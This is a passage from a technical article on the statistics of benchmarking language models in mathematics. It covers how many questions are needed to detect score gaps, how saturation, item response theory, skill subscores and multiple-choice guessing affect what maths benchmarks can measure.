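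Repeated runs can also give a misleading margin of error. Some leaderboards run the same questions several times and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, does this. Its published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

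Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, but this can turn randomness in the answers into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove. Suppose a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always picks its likelier answer, so every rate above a half becomes 1 and every other rate becomes 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8 the noise came mainly from the answers, and at 0.2 it came mainly from the questions, but the total was about the same.

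### From a gap to a number of questions

A comparison of two models can show a difference that isn't real or miss a real one. Researchers usually limit the risk of the first error to 5%. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

These two choices fix the number of questions. To keep false alarms at 5%, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap scatters around the true gap, δ. For 80% of measurements to land beyond the threshold, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in all. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference on one question. Solving for n gives

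n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

with z_α/2 = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

Miller applies this to a gap of 3 points with V = 1/9 and gets 969 questions, from which comes the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. There is a slip in the example. Miller derives 1/9 from success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give 1/12, which needs only 727 questions. (A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third.)

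The larger problem is that the example assumes no luck in the answers, as if each model had answered every question many times. With one answer per question, the same assumptions give V = 5/12, and about 3,630 questions are needed. Wang's rule requires fewer, with V = 1/4 and about 2,180 questions for models that get about half the questions right. Either way, 1,000 questions answered once aren't enough to detect a 3-point gap between two models in the middle of the scale. Under Miller's assumptions, each model would have to answer each of the 1,000 questions about eleven times to detect that gap.

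The formula also works in reverse. For a test of fixed size, the minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the test finds with the stated probability:

δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, where going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (With the corrected variance it goes from 12.9 to 6.8.)

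Putting Wang's rule into this formula gives a rough figure, in percentage points, for each of the main maths tests when models answer each question once.

| Test | Questions | Scores near 50% | Scores near 90% | Scores near 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 30 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (private problems) | 41 | 21.9 | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
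| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Some of these gaps can't occur. If a model scores 90% on the AIME, its successor can be at most 10 points better, not 15. A model that scores 98% on MATH-500 can be beaten by at most 2 points, and the test reliably detects an improvement only if it is nearly that large.

### Why a saturated test loses power

The detectable gap in the table gets smaller as scores rise, but the gaps between models shrink even faster as scores approach 100%. Saturated tests therefore make models harder to tell apart.

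Suppose a fraction b of the questions are ones that only the stronger model gets right, and a fraction c are ones that only the weaker model gets right. Statisticians call these questions discordant. The gap is then δ = b − c, and the variance of the difference is

V = b + c − (b − c)²

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap between their scores. They cost as much to run as the others but don't help show which model is better.

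On a saturated test, the stronger model alone might be right on 2% of the questions and the weaker alone on 1%. The gap is then 1 point and V is 0.0299, so 80% power requires about 2,350 questions. On a harder test where those figures are 20% and 10%, the gap is 10 points and V is 0.29, so about 230 questions are enough.

The two tests need almost the same number of discordant questions, about 70, because on both the stronger model wins two out of every three. On the harder test, about one question in three is discordant. On the saturated test, one in 33 is, so the researcher has to run ten times as many questions to get the same number of discordant ones.

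Telling two models apart takes more questions as models improve. Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one. By Wang's rule, detecting that improvement takes about 280 questions if the old model scored 90%, about 1,540 if it scored 98%, and about 3,100 if it scored 99%. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the test needs roughly ten times as many questions.

McNemar's test, one of the methods in Chandrahas's software, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. The chance that five tosses all land the same way, heads or tails, is 6.25%, and for six tosses it is 3.1%. So two models have to differ on at least six questions before the difference can be significant at the 5% level, however many questions they answer.

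Several published comparisons fall short of that. A perfect score on the AIME beats 27 out of 30 by three questions, and two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided 25% of the time. The top and fifth scores on MATH-500 are five questions apart. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, and Claude Fable 5 solved 37. Astra may well be better at maths, but even if it solved every problem that Fable 5 did, a lead of three problems is too small to establish that.

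### How much one question tells you

Whether a question is discordant depends on which two models take the test. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, describes the questions themselves. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together and places both on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

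P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is now the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

The theory also gives the amount of information that a question provides about a model's ability:

I = a² P(1 − P)

Information adds up over the questions in a test, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a given a, the information is greatest at P = 0.5, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. At P = 0.98 it is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. For a model that gets 98% on GSM8K, all 1,319 questions therefore give about as much information as roughly 100 questions that it had an even chance of solving, if the questions discriminate equally well. The formula is symmetrical, so a question that a model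 solves 2% of the time gives equally little information. Tier 4 was nearly in this position when it opened, with a top score of about 5%.

Suppose a model's ability rises by half a unit on a test where a = 1. Its chance of solving a question it used to solve half the time rises from 50% to 62%, but the same improvement raises its chance on a much easier question only from 98% to 98.8%.

Two questions of equal difficulty can also differ in discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two problems solved by the same fraction of models need not be equally informative. If half of all models solve each problem, but the stronger half solves the first and a random mix solves the second, only the first helps to rank them. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a question with twice the discrimination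 gives as much information as four.

### What the theory finds in maths benchmarks

Castleman, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Math Benchmarks*, fitted such a model to GSM8K, MATH and MathOdyssey. They found that GSM8K was too easy to measure the leading models of the time well, and MathOdyssey was too hard. They didn't count MATH as a poor match, but that judgement is out of date because the best models have since reached 99% on MATH-500. A poster of the same work, *Rethinking Math Benchmarks for LLMs using IRT*, adds that the models tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and that rankings by overall accuracy changed from one subset of the questions to another.

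A larger analysis, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covered the answers of 12 models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. It used a four-parameter version of item response theory, which adds a guessing rate for each question and a "feasibility", the highest success rate that even an excellent model could reach. Question difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 2 and no guessing, a model at 3.0 would solve a question of difficulty 1.0 about 98% of the time.

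Of the 11 benchmarks, GSM8K ranked last for average information per question and MATH second to last, yet MATH ranked first for discrimination and GSM8K second. This is possible because both sets separate weak models from strong ones very sharply, but the questions are so easy for the strong models that they all get nearly everything right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the 1,000 most informative questions could rank the strong models better than the full collection of 41,871. They compared both rankings with one based on two public leaderboards where people vote for the answer they prefer. The rank correlation with the voters was 0.24 for the full collection and 0.90 for the selected questions. If there were seven models, as these correlations suggest, the full collection put 13 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the voters, and the selection put 20.

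I would not lean heavily on that result,

 because seven models are very few and the voters judged answers of every kind, not only mathematical ones. The estimates for individual questions are also shaky. Each question has only 12 right-or-wrong results behind it, one per model, and Zhou and colleagues use them to estimate four numbers. If every model fails a question, the data can't show whether it is extremely hard or simply broken, so the model may record a very hard question as one with low feasibility. This could make the difficulty ceiling look lower than it is.

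Wang doubts more generally that a single answer per question can reliably show whether a particular question is good or bad when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. MathArena reduces this problem by averaging each model's score over several attempts at each question. Dekoninck and colleagues then use item response theory to combine these averages across their benchmarks into one figure for each model.

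Most versions of the theory also assume that a test measures a single ability. This is more plausible for a test of a thousand integrals than for one that mixes geometry, probability and algebra. BenchMIRT, a version built by the non-profit research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once. Testers can also use the theory to choose questions that suit each model as the test goes along. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that this gave less variance on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

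### Very small tests

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. With few results, the curve is a poor fit. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test how poor. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. Then they checked how often the interval around the measured score contained the true accuracy.

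A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 100 questions, intervals from the standard formula contained it 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they did so less often. Bootstrapping, in which a computer resamples the actual results many times, also gave intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Coverage was also too low when Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons between two models.

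The standard formula fails worst at the ends of the scale. If a model gets everything right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals when they applied the formula to MathArena's results on one of the 2025 AIME papers, which has 15 questions.

Wilson's interval, which they recommend for a single model's score, avoids this. For a perfect score, its lower end is n/(n + 3.84). A model that gets 15 out of 15 could have a true success rate as low as 80%, and one that gets 30 out of 30 could have a rate as low as 89%. For comparing two models on a small test, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. They don't say how many questions make the standard formula safe, though their paper's title implies that fewer than a few hundred is too few.

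### Errors that more questions don't shrink

Some researchers think the usual standard errors are much too small, even on large tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Messing's claim that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper gives 53 to 70%, which would make the true standard errors two to three times as large as those reported.

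But that figure comes from tests of safety and political ideology in which other language models grade the answers. On the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Grading adds very little variance on a maths test with a definite final answer, even when a language model does the grading, as at MathArena.

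Messing's analysis of MMLU is a better guide, because MMLU is scored against an answer key, not by a judge. The questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. Intervals that ignored the prompt were only slightly too narrow, containing the true score 91% and 93% of the time on the two smallest budgets, against a target of 95%. So the claim that standard errors are half the size they should be doesn't carry over to maths benchmarks, although Messing didn't test one.

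The wording of the prompt can change a model's score even on a very large test. Average accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four reasonable wordings. Adding questions doesn't reduce that difference, because every question uses the same prompt. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

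Rewording the prompt may shift the two models' scores by different amounts, which would change the gap between them. A researcher who uses 2,350 questions to detect a 1-point gap should therefore run them with several wordings, since the result may otherwise hold for only one.

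## What is lost when one benchmark covers many topics?

The question counts so far were for one comparison between two overall scores. People who run a broad benchmark usually also want to see where each model is strong or weak, and each of those finer comparisons uses only a fraction of the questions.

### Dividing a thousand questions

Suppose a benchmark spreads 1,000 questions evenly over 50 skills, so that each skill gets 20. A model that answers 16 of the 20 questions on one skill correctly scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 points. The 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, while Wilson's interval runs from 58% to 92%. If all 1,000 questions tested that skill and the model still scored 80%, the 95% interval would extend about 2.5 points either way.

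The table gives some cases in between. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power, by Wang's rule for paired comparisons.

| Skills covered | Questions per skill | Margin of error on a skill score of 80% | Smallest detectable gap on one skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 250 | ±5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | ±7.8 points | 11.2 points |
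| 50 | 20 | ±17.5 points | 25.0 points |

With 50 skills the test can't reliably detect any improvement on a score of 80%, because only 20 points remain above it.

A tester might settle for distinguishing a model that scores 75% on a skill from one that scores 85%. If the models answer different questions, the power formula gives about 250 questions per skill. Covering 50 skills would then take 12,500 questions, two and a half times the size of the MATH test set. Pairing, where both models answer the same questions, roughly halves both figures. With only 20 questions per skill, an unpaired comparison would detect the 10-point gap about one time in eight.

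Shalyt and colleagues use the example of MathBench, which runs from basic arithmetic to college mathematics in English and Chinese. They count 4% of its questions as university-level mathematics in English, or 40 in every 1,000. A score of 80% on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, and separate scores for calculus and linear algebra would rest on even fewer questions. A tester could pool the two languages, but even if that doubled the number of questions, the margin would still be about 9 points.

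### Fifty chances of a false alarm

Suppose two models are equally good at all 50 skills, and a tester compares them on each one with a 5% false-positive rate. On average, 2.5 of the 50 comparisons will show a significant difference by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

With 20 questions per skill, the accidental gaps are also large. If both models have an 80% chance of solving each question on every skill, and are tested on different questions, the standard error of each gap is 12.6 points, and the largest of the 50 gaps will typically be about 30 points. Readers would see that gap as a striking weakness and could probably think of a reason for it, even though it arose by chance.

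The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Each of the 50 comparisons then has to be significant at the 0.1% level, so telling 75% from 85% takes about 540 questions per skill, or 27,000 in all. A looser method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It suits a first search for weak skills, when someone will check the candidates with new questions.

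A tester who decides in advance to compare two models only on integration makes one comparison and doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But if a developer tries its model on twenty narrow benchmarks and publishes only the one it wins, the correction has to count all twenty.

### What the overall score still measures

A narrow set uses many questions to support one claim about a model's ability. Each question is no more informative about overall ability than it would be in a broad benchmark. An integral is just as hard, and separates the same models, whether the next question is another integral or a problem in probability.

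The 1,000-question broad test would easily detect a model that had improved by 10 points on every skill. If the model improved by 10 points on only one of 50 skills, its overall score would rise by 0.2 points. Detecting that rise would take about 630,000 questions, while detecting the improvement directly would take about 250 questions on that skill.

The overall score is also an average over the topics the benchmark's makers chose. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 language models on school problems sorted by skill. Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 had almost the same overall score, 62% and 63%. But Gemma scored 94% on adding and subtracting multi-digit numbers and 19% on comparing fractions, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%.

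On a test made only of those two skills, with equal numbers of questions on each, Gemma would score 56.5% and phi-2 56%. With three arithmetic questions for every fraction question, Gemma would score 75% and phi-2 39%. With three fraction questions for every arithmetic question, phi-2 would score 73% and Gemma 38%. Adding questions would make each of these results more precise but wouldn't settle which model is better, because that depends on the mix.

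### Questions that need several skills at once

A broad test can also mix skills within a single question. Shalyt and colleagues name FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, as examples.

When each question needs several skills, the overall score can understate how much models differ in any one of them. Suppose each question needs five skills, and a model applies each of them correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It solves 0.9⁵ of the questions, or 59%. A model that is equally good at four of the skills but applies the fifth correctly only 80% of the time solves 52%. The 10-point difference in the skill becomes a difference of less than 7 points in the score.

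Detecting that difference takes about 900 unpaired questions, compared with about 200 if the questions tested the fifth skill alone. FrontierMath has 338. Even with 900 questions, a tester would learn only that one model was worse, not which of the five skills was responsible. These figures are only an illustration, because real skills aren't independent and a good model may catch its own mistakes.

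Mixed questions are still the right choice for some purposes. The only way to find out whether a model can complete a piece of research-level mathematics is to ask it to, because five separate skill scores wouldn't show that it can combine the skills.

### Generating the questions

The trade-off matters only if questions are scarce. MathCAMPS is designed to make them plentiful by generating them from the Common Core, a school curriculum that 41 US states have adopted. The curriculum divides mathematics into "standards", each describing one skill a child should have, such as solving pairs of simultaneous linear equations in grade 8. Mishra and colleagues chose 44 standards from kindergarten to grade 8.

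Each standard has a handwritten set of grammar rules, which a program uses to generate random symbolic problems. For most standards, SymPy works out the answer. GPT-4 turns the symbols into a word problem, often on a random theme such as pirate ships, and then translates the word problem back into symbols without seeing the originals. If the new symbols give a different answer, the program discards the word problem. In a hand check of 245 word problems, 30 didn't match their original symbols, and this filter caught 25 of them. About 2% of the problems that passed the filter were still mismatched.

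The resulting set has 4,900 problems, about 111 for each standard, plus follow-up questions that change a number or add a fact. With 111 problems, a score of 80% on one standard has a margin of about 7 points, much smaller than 18. The whole set, including the follow-ups, cost about $330, or 3.4 cents a question. At that price, the 12,500 questions needed for 50 skills would cost about $425.

Some of the differences between models on individual skills are too big to be noise. Claude 3 Opus scored 89% overall and Claude 3 Sonnet 86%, but on word problems about adding and subtracting fractions Opus scored 70% and Sonnet 34%. That gap is nearly six standard errors, large enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over all 44 standards and all of the roughly 250 pairs of models. GPT-4o ranked first overall but 22nd on simultaneous equations because, Mishra and colleagues found,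 it kept replacing fractions with rounded decimals.

Other findings are less reliable. The paper lists each model's largest change in rank between its overall score and its score on a single standard, so each change listed is the most extreme of 44. Several are on kindergarten and early-grade standards. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, ranked 3rd overall but 19th on finding the number that makes 10 when added to another. The ten strongest models all scored between 95% and 98% on the kindergarten problems, so one or two questions could probably move a model many places.

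Mishra and colleagues also report that one model beat the other on every standard in only 23% of pairs, and take this as a sign that rankings depend on the choice of skills. But they gave no error bars, and chance alone would produce a low figure. Suppose one model is truly 6 points better on all 44 standards, with scores near 80%. With 111 questions per standard, the standard error of a paired gap is about 3.8 points, so the better model comes out ahead on any one standard about 94% of the time, but on all 44 only about 8% of the time.

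GPT-4 wrote the problems, which may have favoured the top scorer, the closely related GPT-4o. But when Mishra and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write a problem set a tenth of the size, GPT-4o still scored higher than Opus, by 95.4% to 90.9%.

Generating questions works best for skills where a program can both write the question and solve it. The 44 standards are 19% of the curriculum for those grades, and they leave out standards about explaining a pattern or reading a diagram. Generated questions may also be so similar that a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent ones. The same may be true of *PyraMathBench* (2026), which averages more than 1,900 questions in each of its 14 subcategories but derives all 27,215 from 7,404 word problems.

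### Labelling questions by skill

Another approach starts from the skills and collects questions for each. *GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical ability into 12 skills and 26 sub-skills, from recalling theorems to inventing new methods, with problems aimed mostly at undergraduate level and above. In the paper's profile of GPT-5 with thinking mode on, the model scored 100% for evaluating arguments, for example, and 0% for computational and analytical skills.

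There were 40 problems, with one to four for each sub-skill. The 0% for computation comes from two problems, a difficult definite integral and an inequality to prove by rewriting it as a sum of squares. By Wilson's interval, a model that fails both could have a true success rate as high as 66%. The 100% for evaluating arguments also comes from two problems, so the true rate could be as low as 34%.

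The paper nevertheless concludes that GPT-5 has persistent difficulty with symbolic computation, and reports "measurable improvements" over the earlier model o4-mini-high in five sub-skills, which together contain eight problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is small and that the comparison needs caution, since they had no full evaluation of o4-mini-high. GAUSS is best read as a design for a benchmark with some sample questions. Filling it to 250 questions for each of the 26 sub-skills would take 6,500 questions, and many would need an expert to grade a proof.

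### Extracting skills from existing benchmarks

Questions that need several skills can carry some information about each skill, provided that different questions need different combinations. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this information from existing benchmarks. They listed 35 mathematical abilities: 22 kinds of knowledge, such as polynomials or integral calculus, and 13 kinds of thinking, such as spotting errors. A language model marked which abilities each question required, and experts checked a tenth of its work. This produced a grid of ones and zeros, called a Q-matrix, with a row for each question and a column for each ability.

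One study tested 41 models on 2,599 questions from MATH-500 and the maths parts of MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It then used a multidimensional form of item response theory to estimate 35 abilities for each model. A small neural network combines the abilities marked for each question to predict the model's chance of solving it, and is constrained so that more ability can never lower that chance.

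To check the estimates, Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared the estimates for each ability with the models' accuracy on the questions marked for it. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 abilities, and in all three for 9 of those. The abilities with weak correlations mostly had fewer than ten questions. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the estimates and the accuracies come from the same answers.

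Comparing ability estimates across benchmarks is a harder test. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those, the models' rankings correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation was 0.66. However, the 41 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1. A model that is better at everything will rank higher on every ability in every benchmark, so correlations like these could arise even if there were only one ability. It would help to know whether a model's algebra estimate from MMLU predicts its algebra performance on MATH-500 better than its MMLU geometry estimate does.

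The prediction results are open to a similar objection. Zhang, Gong and colleagues hid a tenth of the questions, fitted the abilities to the rest and predicted which hidden questions each model would solve. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For individual models, the average AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when they fitted the abilities on one benchmark and predicted results on another.

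They compared this with predictions from a model's overall accuracy and from ordinary item response theory, which both scored exactly 0.5. Neither method had any information about the hidden questions, so each gave a model the same chance of answering any of them correctly, which made a score of 0.5 almost inevitable. The 35-ability method had the questions' labels, and may only have learned that questions with certain labels are hard for every model. A fairer baseline would predict each hidden question from the average accuracy of all 41 models on questions with the same labels. If the 35-ability method beat this baseline, that would be evidence that models have distinct profiles.

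The counts of questions per ability show a problem that no statistical model can fix:

| Ability | MMLU maths | MMLU-Pro maths | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 748 | 1,351 | 500 |
| Synthesis and evaluation | 442 | 838 | 330 |
| Operations of numbers | 340 | 300 | 125 |
| Integral calculus | 16 | 113 | 0 |
| Graph theory | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Procedure execution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In MMLU-Pro, the largest of the three, only two abilities have 250 questions or more. One is synthesis and evaluation, which the labels assign to 62% of all the questions, so a score on it is close to an overall score. Two other abilities, constructing a procedure and executing one, have no questions, although carrying out a procedure is surely among the most common things a maths question requires. MATH-500 can't be used to measure how well a model integrates.

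### When a skill score is worth reporting

Schools and licensing bodies face the same problem with human candidates, who often want to know which parts of an exam they did badly on. Testing specialists call the scores for these parts subscores. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) sets two conditions for reporting a subscore. It must be reliable enough that people aren't reacting to noise, and it must contain information that the rest of the test doesn't.

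Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed judging a subscore by whether it estimates a candidate's true subscore more accurately than the total score does. The true subscore is the score the candidate would get with an unlimited supply of questions on the topic. The total is often more accurate, even though most of its questions are on other topics, because it has many more questions and people who are good at one topic tend to be good at the others. In that case the subscore isn't worth reporting.

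*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies this to an American exam for primary school teachers, with 30 questions on each of four subjects. The figures below are the share of squared error that each method removes, compared with giving every candidate the average score.

| Subject | Subscore alone | Total score alone | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
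| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore is a better guide to a candidate's ability in its subject than the total score. For science, the total score is a better guide than the candidate's score on 30 science questions.

In a survey of 25 exams in use, 16 had no subscore that gave information beyond the total score. Simulations suggested that to add such information, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions or more and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for noise.

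With fewer questions, the results can be badly misleading. Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' exam into three short forms of similar difficulty, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science questions. Of the 6,035 candidates who scored in the bottom quarter or so for science on one form, 34% scored above that level on a second and 49% on the third. If the first form had been used to assign extra science lessons, many of these candidates would have received them because of bad luck.

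Experts may distinguish skills that test scores don't separate. An expert committee identified seven areas of performance for iSkills, a test of computer literacy, but the candidates' answers showed only one underlying factor, so the testers now report a single score.

### Do language models have separable skills?

Feinberg and Wainer condense the test into one equation. The value of a subscore, relative to the total, is approximately

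1.15 + 0.51 r₁ − 0.67 r₂

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise. The subscore is worth reporting if the result is above 1.

Reliability depends on who takes the test as well as on how long it is. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the test-takers. Suppose a group of leading models have true scores near 80% on some skill, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 20 questions the reliability is about 0.10, and the equation gives a value above 1 only if the skill's correlation with the rest of the test is below 0.30. With 1,000 questions the reliability is about 0.85, and a correlation of up to 0.87 is acceptable. (The equation comes from simulated licensing exams, and a reliability of 0.10 is far outside the range of its worked examples, so the 0.30 is very rough.)

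Across the 22 models in the MathCAMPS paper's table of scores by grade, scores on the grade 5 and grade 7 standards have a correlation of 0.98. Each grade has hundreds of questions, so reliability is almost perfect, and the equation gives a value of almost exactly 1. For this group of models, a grade 5 score therefore adds essentially no information beyond the total score.

But those models range from Gemma 2B to GPT-4o, and nearly all the variation is between weak models and strong ones. Among the top five, the correlation is about 0.5. Five models are too few to trust that number, but it points in the expected direction, since differences between models that are similar overall are more likely to be specific to a skill. Averaging over a whole grade also hides differences on single standards, such as comparing fractions, where Gemma scored 19% and phi-2 scored 90%. Skills become more distinct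 as the tester defines them more narrowly, but covering them then takes more questions.

Working out which subscores are useful is also harder when the test-takers are language models, because there are so few of them. Haberman's method relies on estimates from a sample of test-takers and, as *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out, ignores the error in those estimates. Sinharay (2019) shows how to add significance tests. An exam may have thousands of candidates, but with 41 models, an observed correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 0.92, which is too wide to settle whether the skill is distinct enough.

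### Borrowing strength from other skills

The last column of the teachers' table suggests a compromise. Haberman's combined estimate starts from the average subscore and adjusts it for both the candidate's subscore and their total:

estimate = average subscore + a × (subscore − its average) + b × (total − its average)

The weights a and b depend on the reliabilities and correlations. For mathematics they were 0.62 and 0.11. Suppose a candidate got 12 out of 30 in mathematics, when the average was 19.4, and had a roughly average total. Her estimate would be 14.4. Statisticians call this method partial pooling. The combined estimate beat both the subscore and the total in all four subjects. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, also found that estimates of this kind added value more often than plain subscores.

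A benchmark could do the same. Suppose a model scores 80% overall and 60% on the 20 questions for one skill, and that models' true skill scores typically differ from their overall scores by 8 points. The best estimate puts a weight of 0.44 on the skill score and 0.56 on the overall score, which gives 71%. Its standard error is about 6 points instead of 8.9, as if the test had 45 questions on the skill. Combining the scores this way also reduces false alarms, because it shrinks gaps due to chance along with real ones.

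Shrinking a skill's estimate toward the overall score can hide unusual weaknesses. If the model's true success rate on the skill is 50%, its pooled estimate will be about 67% on average, which hides more than half of the shortfall from the overall score. The weights also assume that all skills vary about the overall score by similar amounts, which is least likely to be true of the unusual failures that make a skill worth testing separately. A tester who suspects that a model is bad at integration would do better to write another 230 integrals.

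## What does multiple choice do to a maths score?

Those 230 integrals can be set as open questions or as multiple choice, where the model picks the right answer from a list. Shalyt and colleagues object to multiple choice because it makes a test artificially easy. The options can raise a score because a model can guess or learn something from them. A formula gives the effect of guessing, but only experiments can measure the effect of information in the options.

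### The guessing floor

Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of the questions and picks an option at random on the others. If each guess succeeds with probability c, which is 1/4 with four options, the model's score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can't solve any of the questions still scores c, the guessing floor. With four options, a model that can solve 40% of the questions scores 55%, and one that can solve 50% scores 62.5%. Guessing shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 7.5, because it multiplies every gap by 1 − c.

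Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. The table gives the numbers for 80% power when the two models answer different questions.

| Format | Scores of the two models | Gap | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open answer | 40% and 50% | 10 points | about 385 |
| Ten options | 46% and 55% | 9 points | about 480 |
| Four options | 55% and 62.5% | 7.5 points | about 670 |

The penalty depends on how hard the questions are. For two models of similar ability, guessing multiplies the number of questions by roughly

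1 + c / ((1 − c) × p)

With four options, this factor is 1.35 for models that can solve 95% of the questions and 7.7 for models that can solve 5%. Guessing therefore does only modest harm on a saturated test. It would have done severe harm on a very hard test, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4 at its launch, if that test had been multiple choice.

A tester can rearrange the first formula to estimate p as (score − c) / (1 − c). This removes the floor from the score, but it increases the random error and the gap by the same factor, so the tester needs as many questions as before.

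### Working backwards

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but a model can also use the options to work out the answer. To integrate x·eˣ without options, it has to find a method, such as integration by parts. If the options are x·eˣ, (x + 1)eˣ, (x − 1)eˣ and x²eˣ/2, it can differentiate each one, which is routine, and choose (x − 1)eˣ because its derivative is x·eˣ. A thousand multiple-choice integrals would therefore partly test differentiation.

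When a multiple-choice question asks for a definite integral, a model may need only a rough numerical estimate to pick the right option. It can also rule options out, such as a negative value for the integral of a positive function. A model that eliminates two of four options and guesses between the others is right half the time.

### The same questions with and without options

Three experiments gave models the same calculations in both formats. *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of competition problems, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on the hardest of MATH's five levels. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had models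 answer 670 atmospheric science problems both by choosing one of four options and by writing a Python program to compute the answer.

| Questions | Model | Without options | With options | Guessing alone would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARP | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | about 80% | 71% |
| MATH, Level 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | about 52% | about 76% | 64% |
| Atmospheric science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 95% | 71% |
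| Atmospheric science | GPT-5.5 | 53% | 80% | 65% |
| Atmospheric science | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 88% | 59% |

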